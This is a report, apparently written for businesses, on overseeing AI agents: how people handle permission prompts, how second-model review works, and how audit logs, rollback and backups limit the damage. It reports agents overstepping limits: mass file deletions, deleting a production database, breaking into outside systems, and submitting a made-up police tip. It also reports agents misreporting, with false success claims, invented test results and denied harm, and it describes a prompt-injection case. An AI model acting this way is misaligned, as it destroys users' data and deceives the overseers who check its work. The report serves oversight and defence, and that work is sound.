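### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then used the answers to design a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. The permission questions went to 107 of them, because the other eight had never noticed an agent asking for permission. Respondents could agree with several statements.

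| Statement | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| Reads requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims requests | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Has grown less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Checks write, delete or privilege requests more closely | 76.6% |
| Checks unexpected requests more closely | 63.6% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant root access (full control of a machine) | 56.1% |
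| Would never let an agent delete files | 23.4% |

Developers seem to focus on the requests that worry them. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82.2% were more willing to approve a request if the agent worked in an isolated environment. This is a sensible way to handle hundreds of prompts, but it requires developers to recognize a risky one at a glance.

Interview participants described how their attention slipped. One worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another had three hours to deliver some work and didn't read anything. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Approving 50 refunds in a row is weak evidence that the shop's supervisor wants the next 50 to go through without review.

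All of this is self-reported. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts, social media and referrals, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented. The answers also depend on the question, since 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions in general but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Both figures may overstate people's attention, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers refused.

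### What the reviewer sees

Even a careful reader can't catch a danger that the approval prompt doesn't show. Most approval prompts in commercial products display a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. A developer might therefore unknowingly grant root access that they would otherwise refuse.

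A request can also look harmless when its danger lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an outside auditor only summary totals. Malicious text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file, named "report.csv", to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the request itself gives no sign of a problem.

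One study tested whether a better prompt helps. Its 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, and saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
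| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain because only 20 people used each version, so the difference could be due to chance. Harmful requests are also much rarer in real work than in the study, so people may stop looking for them.

The better prompts take about twice as long to read. At these median times, 200 requests would take 54 minutes with the short description and nearly two hours with the best version. A firm can use the better prompt only if it asks for approval less often.

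### Do rules set in advance do better?

Standing rules are one way for an agent to ask for approval less often. Yan (2026) tested them in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

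One group of participants approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model approved eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action (34 people) | Model reviewed first (44 people) | Wrote rules (35 people) |
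|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, their block rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who had to approve each action. It was also 14.5 points lower than with model review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

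The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", so most of the excessive actions came back to them as prompts. They approved 67% of those, while the group that saw every action approved 40%. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in the rules group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. The experiment can't show why this group approved a larger share, partly because its members saw only the actions their own rules sent back to them.

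Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Everyone in the rules group who was asked let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which a user might welcome. Without that call, the gap is still 61% versus 32%. However, the money and messages weren't real, and the four categories were broad. Yan later added people to the rules group without random assignment, though the result was similar in the original random sample.

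The result is less discouraging for a company than for a private user, because an administrator usually writes a company's rules and can find out what the agent's job doesn't require. In the experiment, no task required private information, so "never" would have blocked both attempts to read it and hindered no task. But the participants didn't know what would come up that day, so only 10 of the 35 chose it. The shop, however, knows that its support agent never has to delete a customer record, so it can forbid this outright.

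In Yan's second group, the model's review referred every excessive action to a person, as intended, but people approved 46% of those actions.

### Review by a second model

A firm can instead let the reviewing model refuse actions itself. OpenAI introduced this for its coding agent Codex in April, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Codex works freely inside its sandbox, and a separate agent approves or refuses requests to go beyond it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". After a refusal, Codex has to find a safer way or ask the user.

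OpenAI reports that sessions in this mode stop for a person roughly 200 times less often, and that the model reviewing requests approves about 99% of them. That is a higher share than Claude Code's users approve, even though a model doesn't get tired of prompts, so the approval rate alone is a poor measure of how carefully requests are reviewed.

Anthropic's version, called auto mode, lets Claude Code read files and edit the current project without review. A model checks riskier actions, such as most shell commands. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to approve something dangerous.

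In the test with planted commands, auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 commands shown to the testers. The testers refused only six of the commands that it would have let through, so using both would have stopped 943.

Those commands were clearly dangerous, and auto mode does somewhat worse on subtler ones. In an earlier Anthropic test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the code's history. Auto mode also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Yan cites an outside stress test in which automated permission systems missed some violations when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

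Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users may prefer manual approval for riskier work, so this doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference.

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. A firm that uses these products should therefore check who or what approves its agents' actions.

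### When "needs approval" doesn't mean a prompt

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and review by a model they could barely see or control.

Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the permission was set to "Needs approval". A record in the browser marked the action as not requiring approval. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. A draft does little harm, but a firm might easily take "Needs approval" to mean that a person sees every request.

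Among the other products, Codex had a separate setting for model review, which was off by default and applied to every tool in the session. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. The products may have changed since then, and Michael and Roesner could see only what a user sees. A firm can repeat their test by asking its agent to make each kind of change on a test account and noting which changes trigger an approval prompt.

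They also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from academic papers, and identified three common aims. Twelve systems tried to reduce the user's work, eleven had formally defined rules, and twelve enforced the rules without relying on a model's judgment. No system did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which a company would need to do whenever an agent's job changes.

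### After a refusal

Refusing one request may not stop the agent from reaching the same result another way. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from Codex. After a while Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach.

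Anthropic's auto mode includes an instruction not to work around a block, and hands control to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, recommends telling the agent why it may not do something, for example because it would disrupt a live system. He says this works much better than a bare refusal, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. But an agent can still ignore an explanation, so if the supervisor refuses a $180 refund, the payment system also has to reject three $60 refunds on the same order.

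### The case against routine approval

Brandwine also argues against routine approval. In an interview with The Register, quoted by The Next Web, he said that people repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but miss a real emergency after weeks of false alarms.

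Amazon instead makes whoever deploys an agent responsible for what it does, even if nobody approves each step. It also sets fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower rules for each task. The Next Web's article contains no measurements to support Brandwine's view of reviewers, but Anthropic's testers did get worse in the way he describes.

Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument. On December 1, it previewed AWS Greenlight, a service that uses mathematical logic to prove that an agent will stay within a company's rules. Wheatley (2026) presents it in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* as a way to avoid constantly waiting for people. Such a proof doesn't prevent mistakes that the rules allow. For example, an agent allowed to issue any refund under $200 can still send $180 to the wrong customer.

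Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. Some users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

Routine approval can be unfair to the reviewer as well. According to The Next Web, IBM warns that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". A supervisor who has to approve a refund every 16 seconds has no time to investigate, but if a refund turns out to be bad, the log will still record that the supervisor approved it.

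### Where approval is still worth the time

These arguments are stronger against prompts for routine actions than against approval for rare actions that could do serious damage. Even the critics keep human approval for those rare actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after the Kiro outage.

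A person can also use information that neither model has. A payroll clerk can phone an employee to ask whether they changed their bank account. A manager knows whether "clean up the old orders" meant archiving them or deleting them. Auto mode most often got this kind of question wrong.

Asking for approval less often also leaves more time for each request. Suppose the shop's support agent takes 600 actions a day, of which 12 are refunds above the cap. If a supervisor spent 16 seconds on each of the 600, approval would take two hours and 40 minutes. If the supervisor reviewed only the 12 large refunds, they could spend five minutes on each and finish in an hour. Five minutes is enough time to open the order and check whether the customer has returned the goods.

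Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so reducing the number of approval requests is not enough. Each request should also show what the action will do and what the user originally asked for.

The shop can measure whether its approvals work by copying Anthropic's method. It could occasionally add a false refund request to the supervisor's queue and set the payment system to reject it whatever the supervisor decides. If the supervisor approves most of these, the shop shouldn't rely on approval to stop false requests that aren't tests, and should set a daily refund limit that no approval can override.

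## Can the organization see what an agent wrote, and undo it?

If reviewers approve most harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, a firm has to find and repair some bad writes afterward. To find them, it needs an audit log, a record of who did what, when and under whose authority, stored where the agent can't access it. To repair them, it needs rollback, which returns a system to its state before a change. A shop that can't tell which orders its agent changed may have to restore all its orders or none.

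### What a log entry has to contain

Suppose a customer complains that a parcel went to a stranger. The shop looks up order 4127 and finds that its delivery address changed on Tuesday at 2:07 p.m. What else the shop can learn depends on whether the AI support agent had its own identity or used a worker's login.

| Field | Agent with its own identity | Agent using the worker's login |
|---|---|---|
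| Who or what started the task | M. Ortiz, from support ticket 881 | M. Ortiz |
| Agent and version | Support agent, release 14 | Missing |
| Credential | A five-minute token for address changes | M. Ortiz's login |
| Action | Change the address on order 4127 | Change the address on order 4127 |
| State before | 12 Mill Lane | Often missing |
| State after | 21 Hill Road | 21 Hill Road |
| Approval | None needed for orders that have not shipped | Missing |

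Recording the agent's version with each edit helps the shop find related errors. If wrong addresses began to appear after release 14, the shop can search for every edit made by that release. The version number should change whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change, since each can alter what the agent does.

The shop can restore the old address if the log includes it, but otherwise knows only that something changed. Old addresses are personal data, though, so the shop also has to limit who can read the log and how long it keeps the entries.

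When an agent runs on a schedule instead of at a person's request, the log entry should name the schedule and the employee who owns it. For approvals, the log should record the approver's name and what they saw, because what they saw affects how likely they were to catch a mistake.

The order system or a gateway should write these log entries, because the agent's own report may be wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* cites an agent that reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. The agent's credential also shouldn't let the agent edit or delete the log. Only 49% of Illumio's respondents said they could fully see and audit every action an agent takes.

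### When an agent's write looks like a person's

If Ortiz changes 30 addresses on Tuesday and the agent changes 200 more under her login, the log shows 230 changes by Ortiz and doesn't record which ones she made herself.

A shared account makes changes even harder to trace. If four agents and a nightly script all log in as "support-api", the log doesn't identify the person or the program. The shop also can't suspend the program at fault without stopping the other four. Baron's survey found that both arrangements are common.

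The shop may be able to work out who did what by comparing the order system's log with the harness's records. This is slow, and it fails if two programs changed the same order at nearly the same time or if the agent used a command line that the harness doesn't record in detail. Giving every task a number and storing that number with each write is more reliable. The shop can then use one search to find everything a task changed, even when several people and agents were at work.

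### How long a bad write can go unnoticed

A log is of little use until somebody looks at it. On July 18, 2026, an Anthropic model made up a tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted it to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic found the submission 72 days later, on September 28.

The case is one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the report, the model's instructions banned purchases, logins and "anything destructive" but not form submissions in general. Bot Mutiny takes the two dates from the police and TechCrunch. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a perpetrator.

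The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its own test logs. The company had a record of the write but had not noticed it. Anthropic told the police nine or ten days after finding it, on October 7 or 8 (accounts differ). Anthropic says it shared the finding once its technical review was complete, but the police called the delay "unacceptable".

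Anthropic says the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. That seems true of the tip, though partly because it ended up in a spam folder.

Anthropic had also been slow to find more serious incidents, in which its models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The models had internet access because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic disclosed three of them on July 30, the earliest from April. Two of the affected organizations said they had not detected the activity, according to Fortune (2026).

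According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found those three break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. In August, a set of transcripts that the scan had missed came to light, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

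Anthropic published that result on September 9 and found the police tip 19 days later. A search for break-ins can easily miss a polite message in a web form, so a firm has to decide in advance which kinds of writes to look for. Writes to any system outside the firm would be a good start.

These were tests, with no customers to complain, so a shop would probably notice many errors sooner. But Anthropic can search its records better than most firms, and it still took weeks or months to notice the errors in these tests.

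A firm that can't read every entry can check a sample, but a small sample is a slow way to find rare errors. Suppose the shop's agent changes 2,000 addresses a day and gets four wrong. If staff check 50 random changes a day, they have about a one in ten chance each day of finding at least one of the errors. On average they would need about ten days to find the first, and by then about 40 customers would have a wrong address. The shop would do better to look for suspicious patterns as well, such as several customers' orders changing to the same address.

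### What agents and their users notice

People usually discover damage to files much sooner. Of the 290 public reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 158 describe confirmed harm and 49 describe a demonstrated attack. Of these 207 cases, 44% involved writes (such as replacing real content with generated data), 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. In 42% of the cases, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on.

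The agents seldom alerted anyone to the harm. In 68% of the reports that include the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognized the harm and apologized, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps.

In the reports that cover whether users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately and 10% noticed later. The remaining 8% stayed unaware, and security researchers reported their cases, which typically involved silent theft of credentials. The true share of unnoticed damage is probably higher, because people can't report damage they haven't found.

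Noticing quickly didn't always help. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, users permanently lost data, with 23% losing all the affected data and 17% losing part of it. Another 29% of cases took substantial effort to repair, and only 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to post about a serious loss than about a file they quickly restored, so the 40% isn't the share of all agents' mistakes that can't be fully undone. The cases do show that many users had no working backup of something they cared about.

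### Five ways to undo a write

How a firm can undo a write depends on where the write happened and how soon somebody notices.

| Method | Example at the shop | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Bring back last week's version of a help page | Files the history doesn't cover |
| Transaction rollback | Cancel a group of price changes before the database makes them final | Anything after the database has made them final |
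| Point-in-time restore | Rebuild the order database as it stood at 9 a.m. | Legitimate writes since 9 a.m., which the restore removes |
| Compensating action | Reverse a mistaken payment | Fees, or money the recipient has already spent |
| Manual rebuilding | Reconstruct orders from emails and bank records | Details that no other record contains |

Version history is the easiest way to see and undo what an agent wrote, but it has more gaps than many developers expect. Git, the most common version control system, tracks only selected project files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that the files developers tell Git to ignore are often the sensitive or very large ones. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent working in the project can delete. A copy of the repository on another server protects against this if the agent can't overwrite that copy too.

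A compensating action is a new write that offsets the old one. Accountants have long corrected mistakes this way, adding a second entry instead of erasing the first. A compensating action is often the only option when the original write happened in another firm's system. But it can also go wrong, so an agent that made a bad payment shouldn't be able to reverse it without review.

None of the five methods can make somebody forget what they have read. If an agent leaks a password, the shop can cancel it, but the shop can't make a customer's leaked home address private again. Nor can it recall a parcel that a stranger has opened, or win back a customer who couldn't check out and bought a kettle elsewhere. In these cases, the shop can only apologize, pay compensation or warn the people affected.

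### When 90,000 writes are in question

Suppose an agent updates the shop's prices and stock levels at 500 writes a minute. If a fault begins at 9 a.m. and nobody notices until noon, the agent will have made 90,000 writes in that time, any of which could be wrong. Agents can work far faster than this. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a September incident in which Claude Code deleted roughly 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, despite instructions to modify only a test copy.

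Suppose 2% of the agent's 90,000 writes, or 1,800, are wrong, and the shop doesn't know which. Over the same three hours, customers and staff made 40 writes a minute in the same database, or 7,200. If the shop restores its 9 a.m. copy, it removes the 1,800 errors, but also 88,200 correct updates and the 7,200 orders, payments and returns. The shop can rerun the agent's updates once somebody has fixed the fault, but it can't rerun the customers' orders.

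With a good log, the shop can leave the live database running and reverse only the agent's writes. A script goes through the 90,000 entries and restores the old value wherever the record still has the value the agent gave it. If somebody has changed the record since, the script leaves it for a person to check. If there are 300 such records, checking them at two minutes each would take ten hours. Checking all 90,000 by hand at a minute each would take 1,500 hours.

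This works only if the log holds the old values and distinguishes the agent's writes from everyone else's. If the agent used a staff account, the script could reverse legitimate changes too. The shop would also still have to deal with customers who bought something at the wrong price.

Limiting the agent's writes would make the problem much smaller. Suppose the database pauses the agent after 5,000 writes until somebody has checked 100 of them at random. If 2% are wrong, the sample has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. The shop could then find the fault when 5,000 writes are in question instead of 90,000.

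### The DataTalks.Club deletion

DataTalks.Club runs online courses in data engineering and related subjects. On February 26, 2026, an AI agent deleted its course platform, including a database with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The site's founder, Alexey Grigorev, published a postmortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, under the name alexeyondata.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. He managed his cloud infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that builds servers, networks and databases from a written description and keeps a "state file" listing what it has already built. Claude advised him to keep this site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

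At about 10 p.m. Grigorev let Claude run Terraform, forgetting that the state file was on his old computer. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build it again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

He asked Claude to find the duplicates and delete only those. While it worked, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed Claude to it, so it could compare the new resources with the old ones. He didn't notice that Claude then unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.

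Claude then said it would run "terraform destroy", because deleting the resources with the tool that created them would be cleaner. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he didn't stop it. But the command deletes every resource listed in the state file, so it removed the live database, the network and the servers. Grigorev found out when he checked the course platform and it was down.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake led to the duplicates but did not damage the live system. The deletion also required a swapped state file, a destructive command run without anyone checking a list of what it would delete, and a credential that covered production. Grigorev is experienced with Terraform, and in a Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he calls the episode a bit embarrassing because he teaches it.

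AWS made an automatic snapshot of the database every night at 2 a.m., so Grigorev expected to find a recent one, but he found none. AWS's event list showed that the snapshot had existed, but he couldn't open it. He filed a support ticket around midnight and upgraded to a faster support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Support answered in about 40 minutes and confirmed that the deletion request had covered the snapshots as well as the database.

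AWS had nevertheless found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see. A support engineer spent 40 to 60 minutes on a call with him and then passed the case to an internal team. About 24 hours after the deletion, AWS restored the snapshot to his account, and he rebuilt the database from it, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev reports that all the homework assignments were visible again. He doesn't say whether any of Thursday's submissions were missing. If AWS restored the snapshot from 2 a.m. that day, it was 21 hours old when the agent deleted the database.

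He blames himself for the incident because he let the agent run Terraform commands and relied on backups he had never fully tested. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews each plan and runs every destructive command himself.

### Backups that the agent can't reach

At DataTalks.Club, as at PocketOS, the command that deleted the data also deleted the backups the customer could see. Each customer's cloud provider had another copy, but neither customer knew about it or could restore it without help.

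Grigorev has since made backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and stores some of them separately with version history turned on. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, but acknowledges that a command can still switch it off. The protection helps prevent accidents, but an agent with an administrator's credential could remove it to finish a task. A backup in a separate account that the agent has no credential for would be safer.

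Grigorev's most useful change may be a daily test of his backups. At about 3 a.m., an automated process builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second process counts the rows in one table to check that the database works, then stops it to save money. He therefore always has a recent copy that he knows he can start. A row count wouldn't reveal 1,800 wrong prices, though, so a shop should also compare some values, such as yesterday's sales total.

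William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was better protected. In November 2026 he asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered the files from the version history in Dropbox, an online storage service. According to Cross, he could do so because Claude could not access that history. A synchronized folder without version history would have been little help, because the service would have copied the deletion too.

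A firm also has to keep backups for longer than it takes to notice an error, and 30 days of backups would not cover a delay as long as Anthropic's 72 days. Keeping one copy a month for a year would cost far less than keeping every daily copy, and would still give the shop an old value to compare with the current one.

### Holding changes until somebody has looked

Discarding a change before it takes effect is easier than repairing it afterward. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent and the real files. When the agent edits or deletes something, YoloFS leaves the original unchanged, stores the change separately, and shows the agent the altered version. At the end, the user sees a list of the changes and decides whether to apply them, a decision the agent can't make.

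YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. If the agent sees an unexpected deletion, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. When some older file systems roll back, they discard everything after the restored snapshot, including the evidence of what went wrong. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes so the user can still inspect them. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files in places the user hasn't yet allowed.

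The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. In one, a tool for tidying code also deleted documentation. Claude noticed the damage and reversed it in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes. For example, it treated the deletion of a source folder as a normal part of deployment. YoloFS still held those changes so the user could reject them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks and asked the user first in the remaining one.

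The protection didn't hinder normal work. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS also reduced the average number of user interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task.

These are promising results, but the test projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code. A missing file is much harder to spot in a list of 3,000 changes than in a list of three. The tests also used a program in place of a human user, so they can't show how often a real person would have rejected the damage in the last three tasks. Given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved, a firm shouldn't count on people to reject such damage.

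YoloFS also covers only files. The request that deleted PocketOS's database went over the network to Railway, so YoloFS could not have held it back. For databases, payments and cloud services, the delay has to be in the system that receives the request, like Railway's 48-hour wait.

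## What do collected incidents show about where the controls fail?

Researchers have collected several hundred agent incidents, including the deletions at SaaStr, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. The collections don't show how often agents cause harm. Most of the reports in them also leave out which controls were in place, so a firm can't easily tell which missing control is usually to blame when deciding which one to pay for. One research group has therefore rebuilt almost a hundred incidents to test what caused them.

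### A count without a rate

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. In 336 of them, a system built on a generative model took the action itself, and 81 of these (24%) harmed somebody. Most of the rest were flaws that researchers reported or demonstrated before anyone was harmed. Across the whole registry, 92 records describe failures that involved no adversary, and 87 of those failures caused harm.

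Of the 336 records, 81 (24%) involved actual harm, but this share is not a failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out over the same period. The percentage also depends on who publishes. One independent research site supplied 75 of the records, and none of those 75 involved actual harm. Without that site the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%.

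Harm is much more common among the registry's fully autonomous agents than among its assistants, but this doesn't show that autonomy caused the harm. The table separates events in actual use from flaws that researchers reported or demonstrated.

| | Assistants | Agents that need approval | Semi-autonomous agents | Fully autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records with harm | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |
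| Records from actual use | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 52 of 169 (31%) | 33 of 59 (56%) |
| Harm among records from actual use | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 (77%) | 30 of 33 (91%) |

Most of the records about assistants describe flaws that researchers found, and these records almost never involve harm. Among events from actual use, harm is common at every level of autonomy, though only two of these events involve agents that need approval. Autonomy may well make harm more likely, but a firm would need to know the number of tasks at each level to find out.

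The registry is even less informative about controls. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether a control held or failed, and no record establishes what access the agent's tools had. Kumar and colleagues disclose that they work for a company that sells agent-security products, and they avoid ranking vendors or controls with these data.

### Rebuilding an incident with and without the hazard

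A report usually blames something for the harm, such as a database that test and live systems shared. ROGUE-AI, a project at Texas A&M University, tests that kind of claim. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, describe how it builds two offline copies of the situation, one with the blamed hazard and one without it, and runs agents several times in each. For a given model, the effect of the hazard is:

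τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here h is the harm and H is the hazard. The "do" means that the researchers added or removed the hazard themselves, instead of comparing situations that may also have differed in other ways. For example, GPT-5.6-luna, one of the models tested, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with a hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 without one (0.2%), so the hazards raised its rate of harm by about 17.7 percentage points.

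The comparison is fair only if the two copies differ only in the hazard. ROGUE-AI checks this by comparing their files, tools and instructions. It also runs a reckless script that should cause the harm in the copy with the hazard and be unable to cause it in the other. Ordinary code then checks the files, databases and payments for harm, which is safer than relying on the agent's own account. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

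In the Replit rebuild, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search in a demo application during a code freeze. A project file explains that the test and live versions share one database. The tests recreate the table of executives, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. In the control condition, the same tests use a temporary database.

Agents wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. But GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing, even in 60 extra sessions, and GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 together wiped the records in one session out of six, so most of the deletions must have come from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rebuild supports the claim that a shared database is dangerous, but it doesn't reproduce how Replit's agent deleted data, because that agent ran destructive commands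 itself rather than a routine test.

### What the 89% includes

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents. When the hazard was present, the five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, depending on the model, compared with at most 1% when it was absent. ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm at least once in 96 of the 108 replications (89%).

The five models reproduced only 57 of the replications (53%) in the main runs. Older or weaker models reproduced another 23, so those reports describe mistakes that the five models seem to no longer make. The last 16 worked only after the researchers changed the rebuild, for example by giving the agent more turns or adding a product feature missing from the original report.

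The remaining 12 include the Kiro and Terraform deletions, rebuilt as cloud operations. The published accounts give the damaging command but few of the steps before it, so this outcome doesn't show that the accounts are false. Each model also ran only three times per replication, so even if none of 15 sessions caused harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 20%.

Harm depended far more on the situation than on the model. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained 2%. A firm that uses one of these models would therefore probably gain more from removing a hazard than from switching to another of the five. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did somewhat better, with harm in 12% of its sessions on 63 replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five.

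The results were similar in real products when the researchers ran ten of the destructive incidents in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code with approval prompts turned off. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, compared with 3 and 4 of 30 for the same two models in the researchers' own software. In the Replit rebuild, both products stopped to ask for permission. All the harm came from one incident, which caused harm every time it was run. Apple's iCloud had moved files online and left empty placeholders on the computer, and the agent copied the placeholders to a new folder and deleted the originals. The copies passed the user's check, so neither a careful agent nor a person reading the command would easily have noticed the problem. A delay before permanent deletion would have helped more than added care or review.

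### How much of the harm involves an attacker?

ROGUE-AI includes 199 verified incidents in which the agent's own choice caused the harm. Of these, 72 happened in real use, and 62 of those 72 had no attacker. Only two of the 72 involved prompt injection, in which malicious text gives the agent instructions. By contrast, 88 of 89 demonstrations by researchers involved an attacker.

In the registry, only 34 of the 81 harmful cases in which a generative system acted (42%) had no adversary, compared with 86% in ROGUE-AI. ROGUE-AI puts ten attack campaigns from security companies' threat reports in a separate group, outside its 72 cases. If all ten had done harm and were added, 62 of 82 cases (76%) would still have had no adversary, so this explains only part of the gap. ROGUE-AI also excludes events from before 2025 and incidents in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted.

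Neither share is a reliable estimate for a company, partly because victims may never notice a quiet theft. But both collections contain many harmful cases without an attacker, which a filter for malicious instructions can't catch.

### Matching causes to controls

Wang and colleagues assigned each incident the cause closest to the agent's decision. Four causes account for 61 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm. Each harm rate below comes from all the replications with that cause, and each range spans the five models. The last column is based on the definitions of the causes, because the researchers didn't test which control was missing in each case.

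| Cause | Incidents | Harm in replications | Control that should have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
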